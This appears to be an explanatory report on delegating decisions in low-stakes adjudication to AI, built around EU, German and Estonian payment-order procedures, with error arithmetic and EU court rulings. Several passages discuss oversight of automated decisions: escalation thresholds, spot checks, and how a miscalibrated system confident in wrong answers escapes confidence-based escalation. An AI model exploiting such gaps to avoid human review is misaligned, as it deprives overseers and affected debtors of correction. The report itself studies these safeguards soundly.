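# Which decisions can safely be delegated to AI in low-stakes adjudication

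## Decisions in an adjudication pipeline and ways to delegate them

Courts, tribunals and private arbitrators adjudicate disputes by making decisions that bind both sides. Much of their work concerns small sums, such as an unpaid invoice, a withheld deposit or a phone bill. Courts handle such cases in bulk, with standard forms and fixed deadlines, and software already does part of the work. An adjudication pipeline is the series of steps that takes a claim from filing to an enforceable decision.

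Most decisions in an adjudication pipeline come before the final judgment, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether AI could replace a judge. These earlier decisions look like clerical work, but a mistake in one can make a party lose the case just as surely. Whether AI can safely take over a decision depends on which decision it is and who would notice a mistake.

Claimants are automating their side too. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reported that Garfield AI, an AI-powered firm, had won a case with no lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work, and that this cost the client less than $1,000. Cheaper filing will probably lead to more claims, which would give courts more reason to automate.

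### One unpaid invoice, from filing to enforcement

Suppose a joiner in Austria restores a dining table for a customer in Germany, who does not pay the 600-euro invoice. Many legal systems offer a shortcut, called a payment order, for debts that nobody seems to dispute. A court issues the order on the creditor's word, and it becomes enforceable if the debtor does not object in time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006) created a version for cross-border debts. Creditors have been able to use it since December 2008, and neither side needs a lawyer.

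The joiner fills in a standard form with the parties' addresses, the amount, any interest, the reason for the debt, the grounds for the court's jurisdiction and a description of the evidence. He does not have to prove anything. He declares that the information is true to the best of his knowledge, and national law may punish a deliberate lie. If a field is missing, the court sends the form back for completion. Because the customer bought as a consumer, only courts in the country where the customer lives can hear the claim, so the joiner must file in Germany.

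Next the court examines only the form to decide whether the claim "appears to be founded". The regulation expressly allows courts to automate this examination. If everything is in order, the court normally issues the payment order within 30 days, and it must tell the customer in the order that it has not verified the joiner's information. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* says the procedure from then on "will lead its own life", and the joiner has nothing more to do.

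The order then has to reach the customer. A signed receipt is enough to prove delivery, but the regulation also allows delivery to someone in the same household or to the customer's mailbox, provided that the address is known with certainty. The customer has 30 days from delivery to object, using a form that comes with the order, and need not give reasons. If he does not object, the court checks the delivery date and declares the order enforceable.

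If the customer does object, the case moves to ordinary proceedings. Nobody examines the dispute about the table before then. The customer might say that a leg came loose after a week, and the joiner might say that somebody stood on it. A judge has to decide what the contract promised and whom to believe, and may award 400 euros instead of 600. If the customer objects but then stops responding, the court may give a default judgment on that basis, without deciding what happened to the leg.

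The last step is enforcement, for instance against the customer's wages or bank account. Enforcement authorities in any participating country must treat the order like a domestic one. A court there can refuse enforcement if the customer has already paid or if an earlier decision on the same debt conflicts with the order, but it may not re-examine whether the customer owed the money.

### Fixed rules and judgment

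The invoice has passed through eight decisions. In most of them, one part applies a fixed rule to given data and another requires interpretation, weighing evidence or discretion, which is the freedom to choose among several lawful results.

| Decision | Fixed rule, given data | Interpretation, evidence or discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the form complete? | Every required field has an entry | Whether a vague account of the debt is enough |
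| Is this the right court? | The customer's address falls in its area | Whether he bought as a consumer or for a business |
| Did the order reach the debtor? | A dated receipt is on file | Whether the address was certain |
| Did the debtor respond in time? | 30 days have or have not passed | Whether something beyond his control prevented him |
| Is the claim good in law? | The due date has passed | What the contract promised |
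| Whom to believe? | Hardly anything | Nearly everything |
| How much to award? | Principal plus interest plus costs | What a badly mended leg takes off the price |
| Whether to enforce? | No objection arrived and no payment | Whether to hold enforcement back during a review |

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, makes the same distinction in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). It separates decisions on objective criteria from those that involve judgement, such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable efforts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, explains that the facts alone don't settle a discretionary decision, because the decision-maker also chooses how much weight to give each fact. A program that applies preset criteria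 to such a decision removes a choice that the legislature wanted somebody to make. The guide advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretion.

Two problems complicate the left-hand column of the table. A fixed rule can produce a wrong result if its data is wrong, and in a payment order nearly all the data comes from one party. If the joiner enters the customer's old address, the software still finds a complete form and a court with jurisdiction, the order goes to a stranger, and 30 days pass, even though every rule has worked as intended. The rule itself can also be out of date. *Automation*, a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute (IOI), concerns Australian welfare payments that a system cancelled automatically, without considering the job seeker's circumstances. Its title refers to a system that stayed the same after the law changed.

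The decisions in the right-hand column are no longer beyond machines. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions, and found that it competently applied precedent. This weakens the oldest reason for keeping machines to the left-hand column, that they could do nothing else, but it does not provide a way to check their decisions in the right-hand one. Checking who told the truth about a table leg means hearing the evidence again, while anyone can verify a count of 30 days with a calendar.

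### Four degrees of delegation

A court can hand over any of these decisions in part. A machine that *prepares* gathers material, such as the due date on the invoice or a summary of what each side says about the leg, for a person who then decides. A machine that *proposes* recommends a result, such as an award of 400 euros, which takes effect only if a person adopts it. A machine that *decides subject to review* produces a result that takes effect unless somebody steps in, and one that *decides finally* produces a result that nobody can reopen. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists similar uses, including fact-finding, summaries, recommendations and decisions, but doesn't divide the decisions by whether anyone can reopen them.

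In practice these categories overlap, as with preparing and proposing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes advice to New York judges that they may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and should independently validate what the tool produces. This is easy to follow for a judge who has settled on 400 euros and wants help with the wording. But a draft judgment has to include an outcome, so a judge who uploads the file and asks for a draft without having decided the case receives a proposal, even if the court calls it drafting.

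Whether an automated payment order counts as deciding subject to review or deciding finally depends on whether the debtor objects within 30 days. If the debtor does not object, the order becomes close to final, and may well do so before any person has read the claim. A court's refusal to issue a European payment order, by contrast, is less final than it looks, because the claimant cannot appeal but can file again or sue in the ordinary way.

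Formal responsibility is separate from the degree of delegation. When an Australian statute lets a system decide, OPC expects the statute to name a person, by title, as ultimately responsible. The statute usually does this by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The named minister or department head then answers for a mistake even if they never saw the decision.

### What "low stakes" means

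A case has low stakes when the sum in dispute is small and the result can be undone, though lawmakers often go by the sum. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Zuständigkeitsstreitwerts der Amtsgerichte* (2025), a German act on the jurisdiction of local courts, raised two limits from 600 to 1,000 euros at the start of 2026. A dispute must now exceed 1,000 euros before the loser can appeal as of right, and a judge may run cases below that ceiling by a simplified procedure of the court's own choosing. Lindloff (2026), in *The reform of jurisdiction comes into force today, January 1, 2026*, gives inflation and the workload of the appeal courts as the reasons, and notes that critics fear weaker legal protection in small cases.

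The critics have a point, because 600 euros is a large sum for some people. Destatis (2025), Germany's statistics office, reports that 30.0% of people in the EU could not meet unexpected expenses, with shares of 16.9% in the Netherlands and 41.3% in Lithuania. A wrong order can cause such a household to miss rent. A judgment can also damage the debtor's credit record, and if a landlord turns the debtor away because of it, the court's later correction will not undo that.

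The debtor cannot always undo the result. A debtor can stop a European payment order within 30 days by sending one form, without giving reasons. After that, the European Parliament and Council allow review only on narrow grounds: late delivery without proof of receipt, events beyond the debtor's control, an order that the court clearly issued wrongly, or other exceptional circumstances. A debtor who forgot about the envelope probably has no ground for review. The same 600-euro order therefore has low stakes in the first month and higher stakes afterwards, but the first month is when the debtor is least likely to understand the order.

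Then there is the matter of numbers. "Low stakes" is a claim about one case and says nothing about the sum of all cases. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, uses the term for situations where "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the average over a long period counts. Christiano had the training of AI systems in mind, but the formal version carries over well. Let ρ be the most harm that a single bad decision can do, k the number of decisions a system makes before it can learn from any given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as it should, within the order of

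ρ × k × √T.

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks over time, provided that ρ × k, the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, stays small relative to everything at stake. For payment orders, a cap on the sum in dispute limits ρ but doesn't affect k, which depends entirely on how soon somebody finds and reports the mistake.

Suppose a faulty interest formula adds 6 euros to every order. No sensible debtor would go to court over 6 euros. After a million orders, creditors have collected 6 million euros they weren't owed, even though each case had low stakes. Christiano makes a similar point about AI in general, that a situation can deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people understand at the time.

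### Who has to act: appeals, spot checks and escalation thresholds

Three forms of oversight can catch a wrong decision, and each depends on a different person doing something.

An appeal, in the broad sense of a party's request that a higher or human decision-maker look again, depends on the party to make it. An objection to a payment order does the same job at an earlier stage, but the debtor has to receive the order, understand it and think a response worth the trouble. *Annexes to COM(2015)495* (EU Monitor, 2015) cites a 2010 survey in which only 6% of respondents had heard of the European payment order. The figure is old, but it suggests how unfamiliar the document may be to a debtor. At later stages, cost also discourages people. An older Bundestag bill, which proposed the same rise from 600 to 1,000 euros, rested partly on the argument that an appeal over so little is hardly worth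 it to the parties if they must pay for the proceedings themselves. That argument may justify abolishing such appeals, but it is also a reason not to count on them as a safeguard.

A spot check is a review of a sample of decisions that nobody has challenged. The court or agency has to draw the sample and pay people to review it, but debtors don't have to do anything. Political scientists call this kind of oversight "police patrols" and the kind that relies on complaints "fire alarms", terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). A spot check corrects only the mistakes in the sample, but if the sample is random, it also gives an estimate of how many mistakes the other decisions contain.

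An escalation threshold is a rule that sends a case from the machine to a person before the decision takes effect. The rule may be based on subject (any dispute over defective work), amount (anything above 1,000 euros) or the confidence the machine reports in its decision. Designers have to set the rule in advance, and a person with enough time to review the escalated cases has to be available. Confidence is the riskiest of the three criteria because it depends on the machine's calibration, which is how closely its reported confidence matches how often it is right. If the machine reports high confidence in its wrong decisions, a confidence rule will not send those cases to a person.

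A short sum shows how much rides on the debtor where objection is the only check. The numbers are invented. A court issues 100,000 payment orders, and 3% of them are wrong, which makes 3,000. One wronged debtor in ten objects, and every one of those objections succeeds. That stops 300 orders and leaves 2,700 standing errors, meaning wrong decisions that no check has corrected. In general,

standing errors = decisions × share wrong × (1 − share of wrong decisions caught).

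At 600 euros each, the 2,700 orders come to 1.62 million euros. If a campaign doubled the rate of objection to two in ten, 2,400 errors would still stand. Halving the share of wrong orders to 1.5% instead would leave 1,350. Objections alone would achieve that only if more than half of wronged debtors sent in the form. So while few people object, a court gains far more from making fewer mistakes than from modest efforts to encourage objections.

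One in ten is a plausible figure. US health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of the public programme for older people. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least in part, so about 9% of all refusals were overturned at least in part. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses 2025 data, found that insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, and 47% and 43% in two other types of insurance.

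The share of unappealed refusals that were mistakes cannot be determined from appeals. It need not be four-fifths, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals probably succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document. Objections to payment orders are similarly unreliable evidence. Some debtors object merely to gain time, and some who owe nothing pay to be rid of the matter, so a low objection rate could occur in an excellent system or a terrible one.

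The sum also doesn't distinguish 2,700 separate slips from one fault repeated 2,700 times. Automation makes the repeated fault, a correlated error, more likely. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that a single design flaw can produce a very large number of invalid decisions, and tells agencies to plan in advance how to find and repair them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that algorithms are often easier to correct than people, so a fault can be easier to remove once it is found. A court that discovers a bad interest formula can replace it and recalculate every order it affected, which it could not do if forty clerks had each misread the rules differently. But someone has to find the bad formula first, and an objection without reasons stops one order without helping the court work out what was wrong with it.

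## Germany's automated payment orders

Instead of the European procedure, the Austrian joiner could have used Germany's domestic payment order, the *Mahnverfahren*, which is also open to foreign creditors. It is older and handles far more cases. The local court in Stuttgart began to run it by computer on 1 October 1982, the other states followed one by one, and since 2009 twelve central courts have processed nearly all of the country's civil payment orders by machine. Only the debtor can start a review of the software's decision.

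### From application to enforcement order

If the joiner worked in Stuttgart, the dispute over the 600-euro table would be purely German. He could apply for a payment order online, on paper or through accounting software, though lawyers and registered debt collectors must file in machine-readable form. He would name the parties and the amount, and pick his type of claim from a numbered catalogue in which repairs are number 26 and phone services number 76. He would also declare that he had already done what the payment depends on, in this case mending the table. He would not attach the invoice. The states' coordinating office for the system, the Koordinierungsstelle für das automatisierte Mahnverfahren, tells creditors in *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2021) not to send evidence, because the court would have to return it unexamined.

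Software then checks the application for completeness, admissibility and, as far as the application alone allows, correctness. It compares the postcode with the town, the type of claim with the court that would hear a dispute about it and, for consumer loans, the interest with a legal ceiling. The system also has limit values, so the court has to review any amount far above the average before the order can go out. When something is wrong, the court writes to the creditor and holds the case until it receives a full answer. Most applications go through on the day they arrive or the next working day.

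The debtor receives a payment order with a preprinted court seal and a note that it is valid without a signature. The court keeps only the data, not an original that a person could read.

None of these checks concerns whether the debtor owes the money. The German entry in the Europäisches Justizportal's *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl* states that the court does not examine this before it issues the order. The welfare organisation Caritas, in *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*, warns debtors that the court doesn't check the amount either. In the European procedure, the court must at least consider whether the claim appears to be founded. German courts did something similar until 1977, when a court officer still checked whether the creditor's account, if true, would entitle him to the money. Parliament dropped this check in a reform act of December 1976, largely to make way for automated processing.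 So it automated the procedure without ever delegating the legal assessment to a machine.

The debtor has two weeks from delivery to object, about half the time the European procedure allows. A form comes with the order, but any written objection is enough, and the debtor can object to only part of the claim. A late objection still counts as long as the court has not issued an enforcement order.

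An objection stops the order but does not by itself start a trial. One of the parties has to ask for ordinary proceedings, and a creditor who asks must first pay the remaining court fees. The creditor can make this request in advance, on the original application. If neither party asks, the claim does not move forward and no judge hears it.

If the debtor does not object, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order once the two weeks are over. The creditor must state what the debtor has paid in the meantime and deduct it from the claim. The enforcement order has the same effect as a provisionally enforceable default judgment, so the creditor can start collecting. The debtor has another two weeks to object, this time without a ready-made form. An objection at this stage sends the case to an ordinary court, and neither side has to pay first.

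### Who uses it

The Stuttgart court alone had handled about 30 million cases in this way by autumn 2022 and issued over 20 million enforcement orders, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024). Enforcement orders came an average of 42 days after the application. The same office broke down the state's 337,000 cases from 2023 by applicant.

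| Who filed | Cases in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses on their own behalf | 195,000 | 58% |
| Lawyers and debt collectors | 112,000 | 33% |
| Private individuals | 15,000 | 4% |
| Public authorities | 15,000 | 4% |

Some of the lawyers will have acted for private clients, so probably more than 4% of the claims came from individuals. Still, the joiner is a more typical user than his customer would be, and a phone company or a collection agency is more typical still. Around nine in ten applications arrived as electronic data files. If a company's billing software bills cancelled contracts for another year, the court can receive thousands of claims with the same error, each with a valid postcode and a plausible amount. This is a correlated error on the creditor's side, and nothing in a single application would reveal it.

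The number of payment order cases fell for a long time and has recently risen again. The national total dropped from 8.6 million in 2005 to 4.8 million in 2019, according to *Erforschung der Ursachen des Rückgangs der Eingangszahlen bei den Zivilgerichten* (Ekert, Meller-Hannich and colleagues, 2023), a study for the federal justice ministry. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, the number then grew from 1.27 million in 2021 to 1.80 million in 2025 (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026). In Hesse it rose 43%, from 429,312 in 2023 to 614,987 in 2025 (Ministerium der Justiz und für den Rechtsstaat, *Justiz-Ministerial-Blatt für das Land Hessen*, 2026). In Bavaria it rose only 2% between 2023 and 2024.

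### How few cases reach a judge

The official figures do not allow the ideal method, which is to follow a year's applications to the end and count the objections, enforcement orders and trials. Ekert and colleagues' national table and the Bavarian tables give the numbers of applications and trials, but not objections. One can still estimate roughly how many applications reach each stage by combining three sources, among them the Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz's *Justizstatistik in Zivilsachen, Familiensachen, Straf- und Bußgeldverfahren sowie in Ermittlungsverfahren* (2025).

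| Outcome | Per 1,000 payment-order cases | Place and period |
|---|---|---|
| The creditor obtains an enforcement order | about 670 | Stuttgart, 1982–2022 |
| The case reaches an ordinary court | 67 | Germany, 2019 |
| The case reaches an ordinary court | 52 | Bavaria, 2024 |
| It gets there only after an enforcement order | 11 | Bavaria, 2024 |

The court figures come from cases that ended in the given year, many of which will have started earlier, so the ratios compare two sets of cases and don't follow one group of debtors. The Stuttgart share covers forty years and may not hold elsewhere. But the gap between the rows is so wide that better data would hardly close it. If the Stuttgart share applied to the whole country, the 4.8 million cases of 2019 would have produced about 3.2 million enforcement orders, compared with 321,000 trials.

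That leaves roughly 1.3 million cases with neither. Some of these debtors will have paid after the first letter, and some orders will never have reached anyone. In other cases, the debtor objected and the creditor didn't pursue the claim. Creditors with bad claims have good reason to give up at that point, so this group probably includes many of the mistakes that objections catch, though the statistics don't show them. The number of trials therefore understates how much objections achieve, possibly by a lot.

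The national figure fell from 96 trials per 1,000 cases in 2005 to 67, possibly because people became less willing to go to court. Ekert and colleagues point out that new civil cases of all kinds fell by about a third over the same years, so the drop in trials may not mean that creditors have become more careful. The cost of losing may be one reason people avoid court. In a dispute over up to 500 euros, the party that loses at judgment pays about 450 euros in court and lawyers' fees if both sides have lawyers. Objecting costs nothing, but a debtor who objects to a 500-euro claim and then loses could end up paying nearly twice that amount.

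A transfer to an ordinary court does not mean that anyone will establish the facts, either. The Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz reports that about 5% of the civil cases that Bavaria's local courts finished in 2024 involved a hearing of evidence. About a quarter ended in a contested judgment, and the rest ended in settlements, withdrawals, default judgments and other ways. The objection mainly helps the debtor by requiring the creditor to make a case.

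### The claims that the machine may not handle

Section 688 of the Code of Civil Procedure excludes three kinds of claim from the Mahnverfahren. The first is a claim by a creditor who has not yet done his part of the contract, such as a joiner who still has to mend the customer's table. The second is a claim against a debtor whose address is unknown and to whom the court would have to deliver the order by public notice. The third is a lender's claim for consumer credit at an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the base rate, which the Bundesbank publishes. If the base rate is 1%, a lender can get a payment order for a loan at 12% but has to sue in the ordinary way for a loan at 14%.

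The credit rule escalates certain claims because of their subject, by excluding them from the Mahnverfahren. It came out of a scandal in the 1980s, when some banks obtained enforcement orders for instalment loans whose terms were so harsh that the contracts were void, and the borrowers had not objected. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a lender could not enforce such an order if it had used the Mahnverfahren when it should have recognised that the claim would fail a court's legal check. Parliament then introduced the exclusion, with effect from 1991.

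The threshold works because it sends loans above it to an ordinary lawsuit, where a judge has more to check. Even if the borrower never responds, the judge may give a default judgment only if the lender's own account supports the claim. The legislature had removed this check from the Mahnverfahren, and the exclusion restores it for the loans most likely to fail it. But the threshold is crude, because a loan just below it can contain an unlawful fee, and under EU case law on consumer credit, courts should look for unfair terms at any interest rate. The threshold also relies on the lender to state the contract date and annual rate correctly, and a lender who described the debt as something else might well get past it.

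Other cases go to court staff but get no more scrutiny. According to the Koordinierungsstelle, courts take individual cases out of the automated process to keep control of the proceedings or for technical reasons. Staff then open a file and add an "N" to the case number. The procedure is otherwise the same, so they do not examine the debt either. They might notice that something on the form looks odd, but they have no invoice to compare it with.

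The rest of the manual work is mostly getting data into the system. Staff type in some of the remaining paper forms, which takes about seven minutes each, while a scanner reads up to 70 barcode applications a minute. They also prepare electronic messages for the software and answer technical questions. The automated process does not cover orders that have to go abroad or to members of NATO forces stationed in Germany. Bavaria's court of audit, the ORH, has criticised the central court in Coburg for employing too many people given its level of automation. The ORH's *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2026) notes that in 2022 each employee in the foreign section opened only 1.27 new cases a day, and that the justice ministry has still not explained its staffing for ordinary casework. Nobody in this exchange proposed using the spare hours to check whether uncontested claims were true.

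### What silence proves

Most debtors who stay silent probably do owe the money. Creditors pay a court fee for every application, even one that fails, which discourages baseless claims at least a little. When Bavaria's local courts ruled on costs in 2024, they ordered the defendant to pay all court costs in 77% of cases and the claimant to do so in 12%. These figures cover all kinds of civil suit, many of which did not begin as payment orders, so they are weak evidence of the error rate for payment orders. They do suggest that claimants with baseless claims are a minority, though not a negligible one.

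When a debtor does not respond to a payment order, the court records a delivery date and no reply. The record is the same whether the debtor agreed with the claim, was in hospital, had moved out the month before, or could not read official German. By law the order carries a notice that the court has not checked the claim, but it also carries a court seal, and a debtor can easily mistake it for a judgment. The lack of an objection therefore does not show that an order was correct. If a court counted every uncontested order as correct, its measured accuracy would depend on how often debtors object.

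The void loans of the 1980s are the clearest evidence that this matters in practice, because those borrowers had a complete defence and did not use it. Nobody knows how often the same thing happens today, since nobody has examined the claims.

Inflated claims are harder to spot than invented ones. Suppose a customer owes 100 euros and the collector adds 60 euros in fees when 30 would have been lawful. The debtor can object to the fees alone, but has to know what a lawful fee is. The software's limit values don't help much, because they catch amounts far above the average and so miss an inflated fee that every collector charges.

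Delivery has a similar weak point. If the carrier cannot deliver the order, the court tells the creditor why, and the creditor can try another address. But sometimes delivery only appears to have worked, for example because the letter went into a mailbox that still had the debtor's old name on it. Although such a delivery doesn't legally count and the two weeks have not begun, the debtor first has to find out about the order, possibly from the bailiff, and then convince a court that he had moved.

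The debtor gets two chances to object, and some disputes reach an ordinary court only because of the second, which comes after the enforcement order. Of the 35,568 Bavarian cases from 2024 that had begun as payment orders, 7,704 (22%) reached court this way. But if Bavaria issues enforcement orders at the Stuttgart rate, it issued about 460,000 that year, and fewer than 2% of them led to a trial.

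How much the second letter helps depends on why the debtor missed the first. If one debtor in five overlooks any given letter by chance, only one in 25 will overlook both. But if one in five has moved away, both letters go to the old address, and one in five will still miss both. Illness, poor German and fear of courts fall between these cases, since they tend to last longer than two weeks. The second letter's threat of seizure may prompt some people who ignored the first to respond, but not those who don't receive it. To estimate how many debtors don't receive the letters, a court could take a random sample of uncontested cases, ask the creditors for the invoices, and check the debtors' addresses against the residents' register.

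## Estonia's payment orders for consumer loans

Estonia has a payment order procedure much like Germany's, and in 2025 its courts largely stopped using it for consumer loans. Judges had concluded that lenders were granting many loans unlawfully and that the procedure gave courts no way to detect this. Estonia's Supreme Court has since asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a borrower's right to object can make up for the lack of a court check.

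### The "robot judge" and the real procedure

Estonia has no "robot judge" that decides small claims on its own, although news stories since 2019 have said it does. Its courts use AI mainly for support tasks such as transcription and translation, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), and their development plan up to 2030 leaves final responsibility with judges even where AI is to help draft decisions. The chief justice, Villu Kõve, supported the idea of automated rulings in 2020, saying that AI might one day settle standard matters from beginning to end, with people involved only in disputes or appeals.

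Estonia has a semi-automatic payment order for claims of up to 8,000 euros, including interest and fees. Creditors apply through the national e-File system, and a single department of the Pärnu County Court handles the applications. Algorithms prepare the orders from the data supplied, while people determine jurisdiction and make sure the papers reach the debtor. The court has ten working days to decide on an application, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. It then sends the debtor a payment proposal. If the debtor does not object within 15 days, or 30 days if abroad, the court issues a payment order, which the creditor can take straight to a bailiff.

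Estonian courts issue payment orders without examining whether the debtor owes the money. According to *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025), a University of Tartu study of payment orders in several EU countries, the creditor only describes the evidence briefly and normally attaches no documents. The court establishes no facts and has no discretion. Automating the procedure would therefore delegate hardly any judgment to AI.

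### The lending check that the form leaves out

The amount a borrower owes on a consumer loan depends partly on what the lender did before signing the contract. Estonian law requires the lender to gather information about the borrower's income, other debts, payment history and household expenses, and to lend only if convinced that the borrower can repay. If the lender breaches these duties, interest falls to the statutory rate, the borrower owes no other fees, and the lender must recalculate the repayments (Tarvis, 2025, *Consumer Creditworthiness Assessment*).

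Teaching slides from the University of Tartu (2026) put the legal ceiling on the yearly cost of a consumer loan at three times the market average, or 3 × 15.62% = 46.86%. In the slides' simplified example, borrowing 2,000 euros for 12 months at that rate costs 937.20 euros. If the lender broke the rules, only the statutory rate applies, which has been 2.15% since July 2025. The loan would then cost 43 euros, and the borrower would not owe about 894 of the 2,937 euros the lender claims. The difference is smaller for a borrower who repays in monthly instalments, but still large.

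An application for a payment order looks the same in both cases. Since 2018 the law has excluded consumer claims from the procedure if the loan costs more than the ceiling or the default interest exceeds three times the statutory rate. Germany's limit is far lower, so Estonia allowed claims on much more expensive loans. A price limit also does not test whether anyone looked at the borrower's bank statements.

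*Krediidivõimelisuse hindamise kohustuse täitmise kontroll maksekäsu kiirmenetluses* (Tarvis and Volens, 2025) quotes a March 2014 ruling in which the Supreme Court told parliament that people who take out quick loans typically know little about the law. The court urged parliament to give them more protection in proceedings where the debtor takes no part, especially in payment orders.

### Why the courts stopped

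In November 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that a lender must prove responsible lending in every type of proceeding, including payment orders, and that the court must examine this even if the borrower does not raise it. The payment order department therefore had to check for responsible lending without the documents it needed to do so.

Tarvis, who also advises the Supreme Court's civil chamber, dates the change in practice to May 2025. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reported that courts had agreed not to process consumer-credit claims in this way "for the time being". They did not close the procedure completely. Tarvis says creditors could afterwards claim at most statutory interest, and Kalamees and colleagues note that courts now ask for the loan contract in some cases. The interest limit avoids the problem because a creditor who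 claims only what the law would allow after a breach can get an order without the court knowing whether a breach occurred.

Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, told ERR News that lenders were giving loans to people who should not have received them, and that by processing the claims "we're just creating more debtors". Another judge at the court, Maris Juha, described the files in ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*. Some lenders checked income only against tax records, asked for no bank statements and paid out within minutes. They justified loans by saying that the monthly payments were less than half of the borrower's income, without considering what else the borrower had to pay. When these borrowers fell behind, they often received a refinancing loan, with interest and penalties calculated on the whole debt.

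At a conference in May 2025, Juha (2025) showed a passage from one lawsuit. The borrower had declared an income of 1,200 euros a month and no monthly obligations. The lender's own query to the tax authority had returned a figure of 877.23 euros. The claimant presented both numbers to the court as proof that the lender had collected and checked the borrower's financial information.

Judges see only the loans that went wrong, so their files cannot show how common irresponsible lending is. They also learned most of what they described from ordinary lawsuits, because payment order applications rarely gave them anything to examine. Still, the lenders did not really dispute the judges' description. Jonna Pechter, chief executive of Bigbank, said her bank always checked borrowers' backgrounds but acknowledged that some lenders paid out immediately without further analysis. In August 2026, however,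 Estonia's consumer disputes committee, the Tarbijavaidluste komisjon (2026), upheld a borrower's complaint that Bigbank had not shown responsible lending on a credit card, an increase in the card's limit and a later loan. The committee cut the interest to the statutory rate. This is one case, and a lender can fail to prove a check it did make, but it shows that a borrower who raises the point can win a lower interest rate.

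Lenders objected mainly to having to file lawsuits instead. Argo Virkebau, whose company owns the collection agency Julius Inkasso, said the fees for a lawsuit were around 20 times higher for the debtor than those for a payment order, and the debtor would still owe the debt. Virkebau expected years of delay and ten times as much work for collectors, and thought the state should regulate lending instead of obstructing collection. Quick-loan companies told reporters they could adapt, but wanted clear and automatic checks of responsible lending.

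The warning about delay seems to have been right. In TF Bank's *Selgitustaotlus* (2026), a letter to the justice minister, the lender invoked the constitutional right to go to court and complained that all county courts had been passing very few consumer-credit cases to judges since 1 January 2026. The suspension escalated cases to judges based on their subject. Before 2025 the procedure had received about 40,000 applications a year, and evidently too few judges were free to take over the loan cases among them. The delay may also cost borrowers money if their loans were sound, because interest may keep running.

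### What the EU's court has required so far

Consumers often don't know their rights, so under EU law a court sometimes has to protect them without being asked. The leading ruling on payment orders is *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012). A Spanish court had received a claim based on a loan contract with a clause on default interest, but Spanish law did not allow it to assess whether the clause was unfair unless the borrower objected. The Court of Justice held that national law may not prevent a court from making this assessment on its own initiative when it already has the legal and factual information it needs. Otherwise a business could deprive consumers of their protection simply by applying for a payment order instead of suing.

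The condition about information leaves a large gap, because an Estonian court normally doesn't see the contract and so usually lacks the information it needs. *Bondora* (2019) narrowed the gap for the European payment order. A lender registered in Estonia was pursuing borrowers in Spain and relied on a Spanish rule that documents were not admissible in that procedure. The Court of Justice held that the court must be able to ask for more information, such as a copy of the contract. Kalamees and colleagues doubt that this extends to the staff who handle payment orders in Estonia, because in Spain such contracts go to a judge.

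Other rulings accept that a court may at first leave unfair terms unchecked, provided that the consumer can easily object and so get them checked. In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), a Polish lender had borrowers sign a blank promissory note (a written promise to pay) and later filled in the amount itself. A borrower who wanted to contest the resulting order had two weeks to state reasons, facts and evidence, and had to pay three-quarters of the court fee. The Court of Justice found that such rules deter consumers from objecting. It ruled similarly on Slovakia's rules in *EOS Slovensko* (2018), where borrowers had 15 days to object and also had to give reasons.

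The rulings so far concern unfair contract terms. In *OPR-Finance* (2020), the Court of Justice turned to the lending check and held that a national court must examine on its own initiative whether the lender assessed the borrower's creditworthiness. It also rejected a national rule that made the loan contract void only if the borrower invoked the breach within three years. The Court has not yet decided whether a court has the same duty in a payment order procedure.

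### The Supreme Court's questions in *Kangi*

Estonia's Supreme Court put that question to the Court of Justice in May 2026, by EU Law Radar's dating, in Case C-572/26. The name *Kangi* is fictitious and protects the parties. The questions, as set out in EU Law Radar's *Case C-572/26, Kangi*, build on one another:

1. Does EU law rule out a payment order procedure in which the court may not examine unasked whether the lender assessed the borrower's creditworthiness, given that nobody examines this at the enforcement stage either?
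2. If so, does the borrower's right to object within 15 or 30 days remedy the defect?
3. If not, and if judges cannot interpret Estonian law to allow the check, must they set aside the law that lets lenders use the procedure for consumer credit at all?

For the second question, the Supreme Court lists five features of the right to object.

| Feature | Effect on a borrower whose lender skipped the check |
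|---|---|
| The borrower need not give reasons | Can object without knowing any law |
| The documents contain nothing about whether or how the lender assessed creditworthiness | Gets no hint that part of the claim may be unlawful |
| The borrower may fail to object through lack of knowledge | Loses the protection by staying silent |
| An objection moves the case to an ordinary court, which can examine the point unasked | Gets the check without having to ask for it |
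| A borrower who loses there risks significantly higher costs | Has a reason to stay silent even when in doubt |

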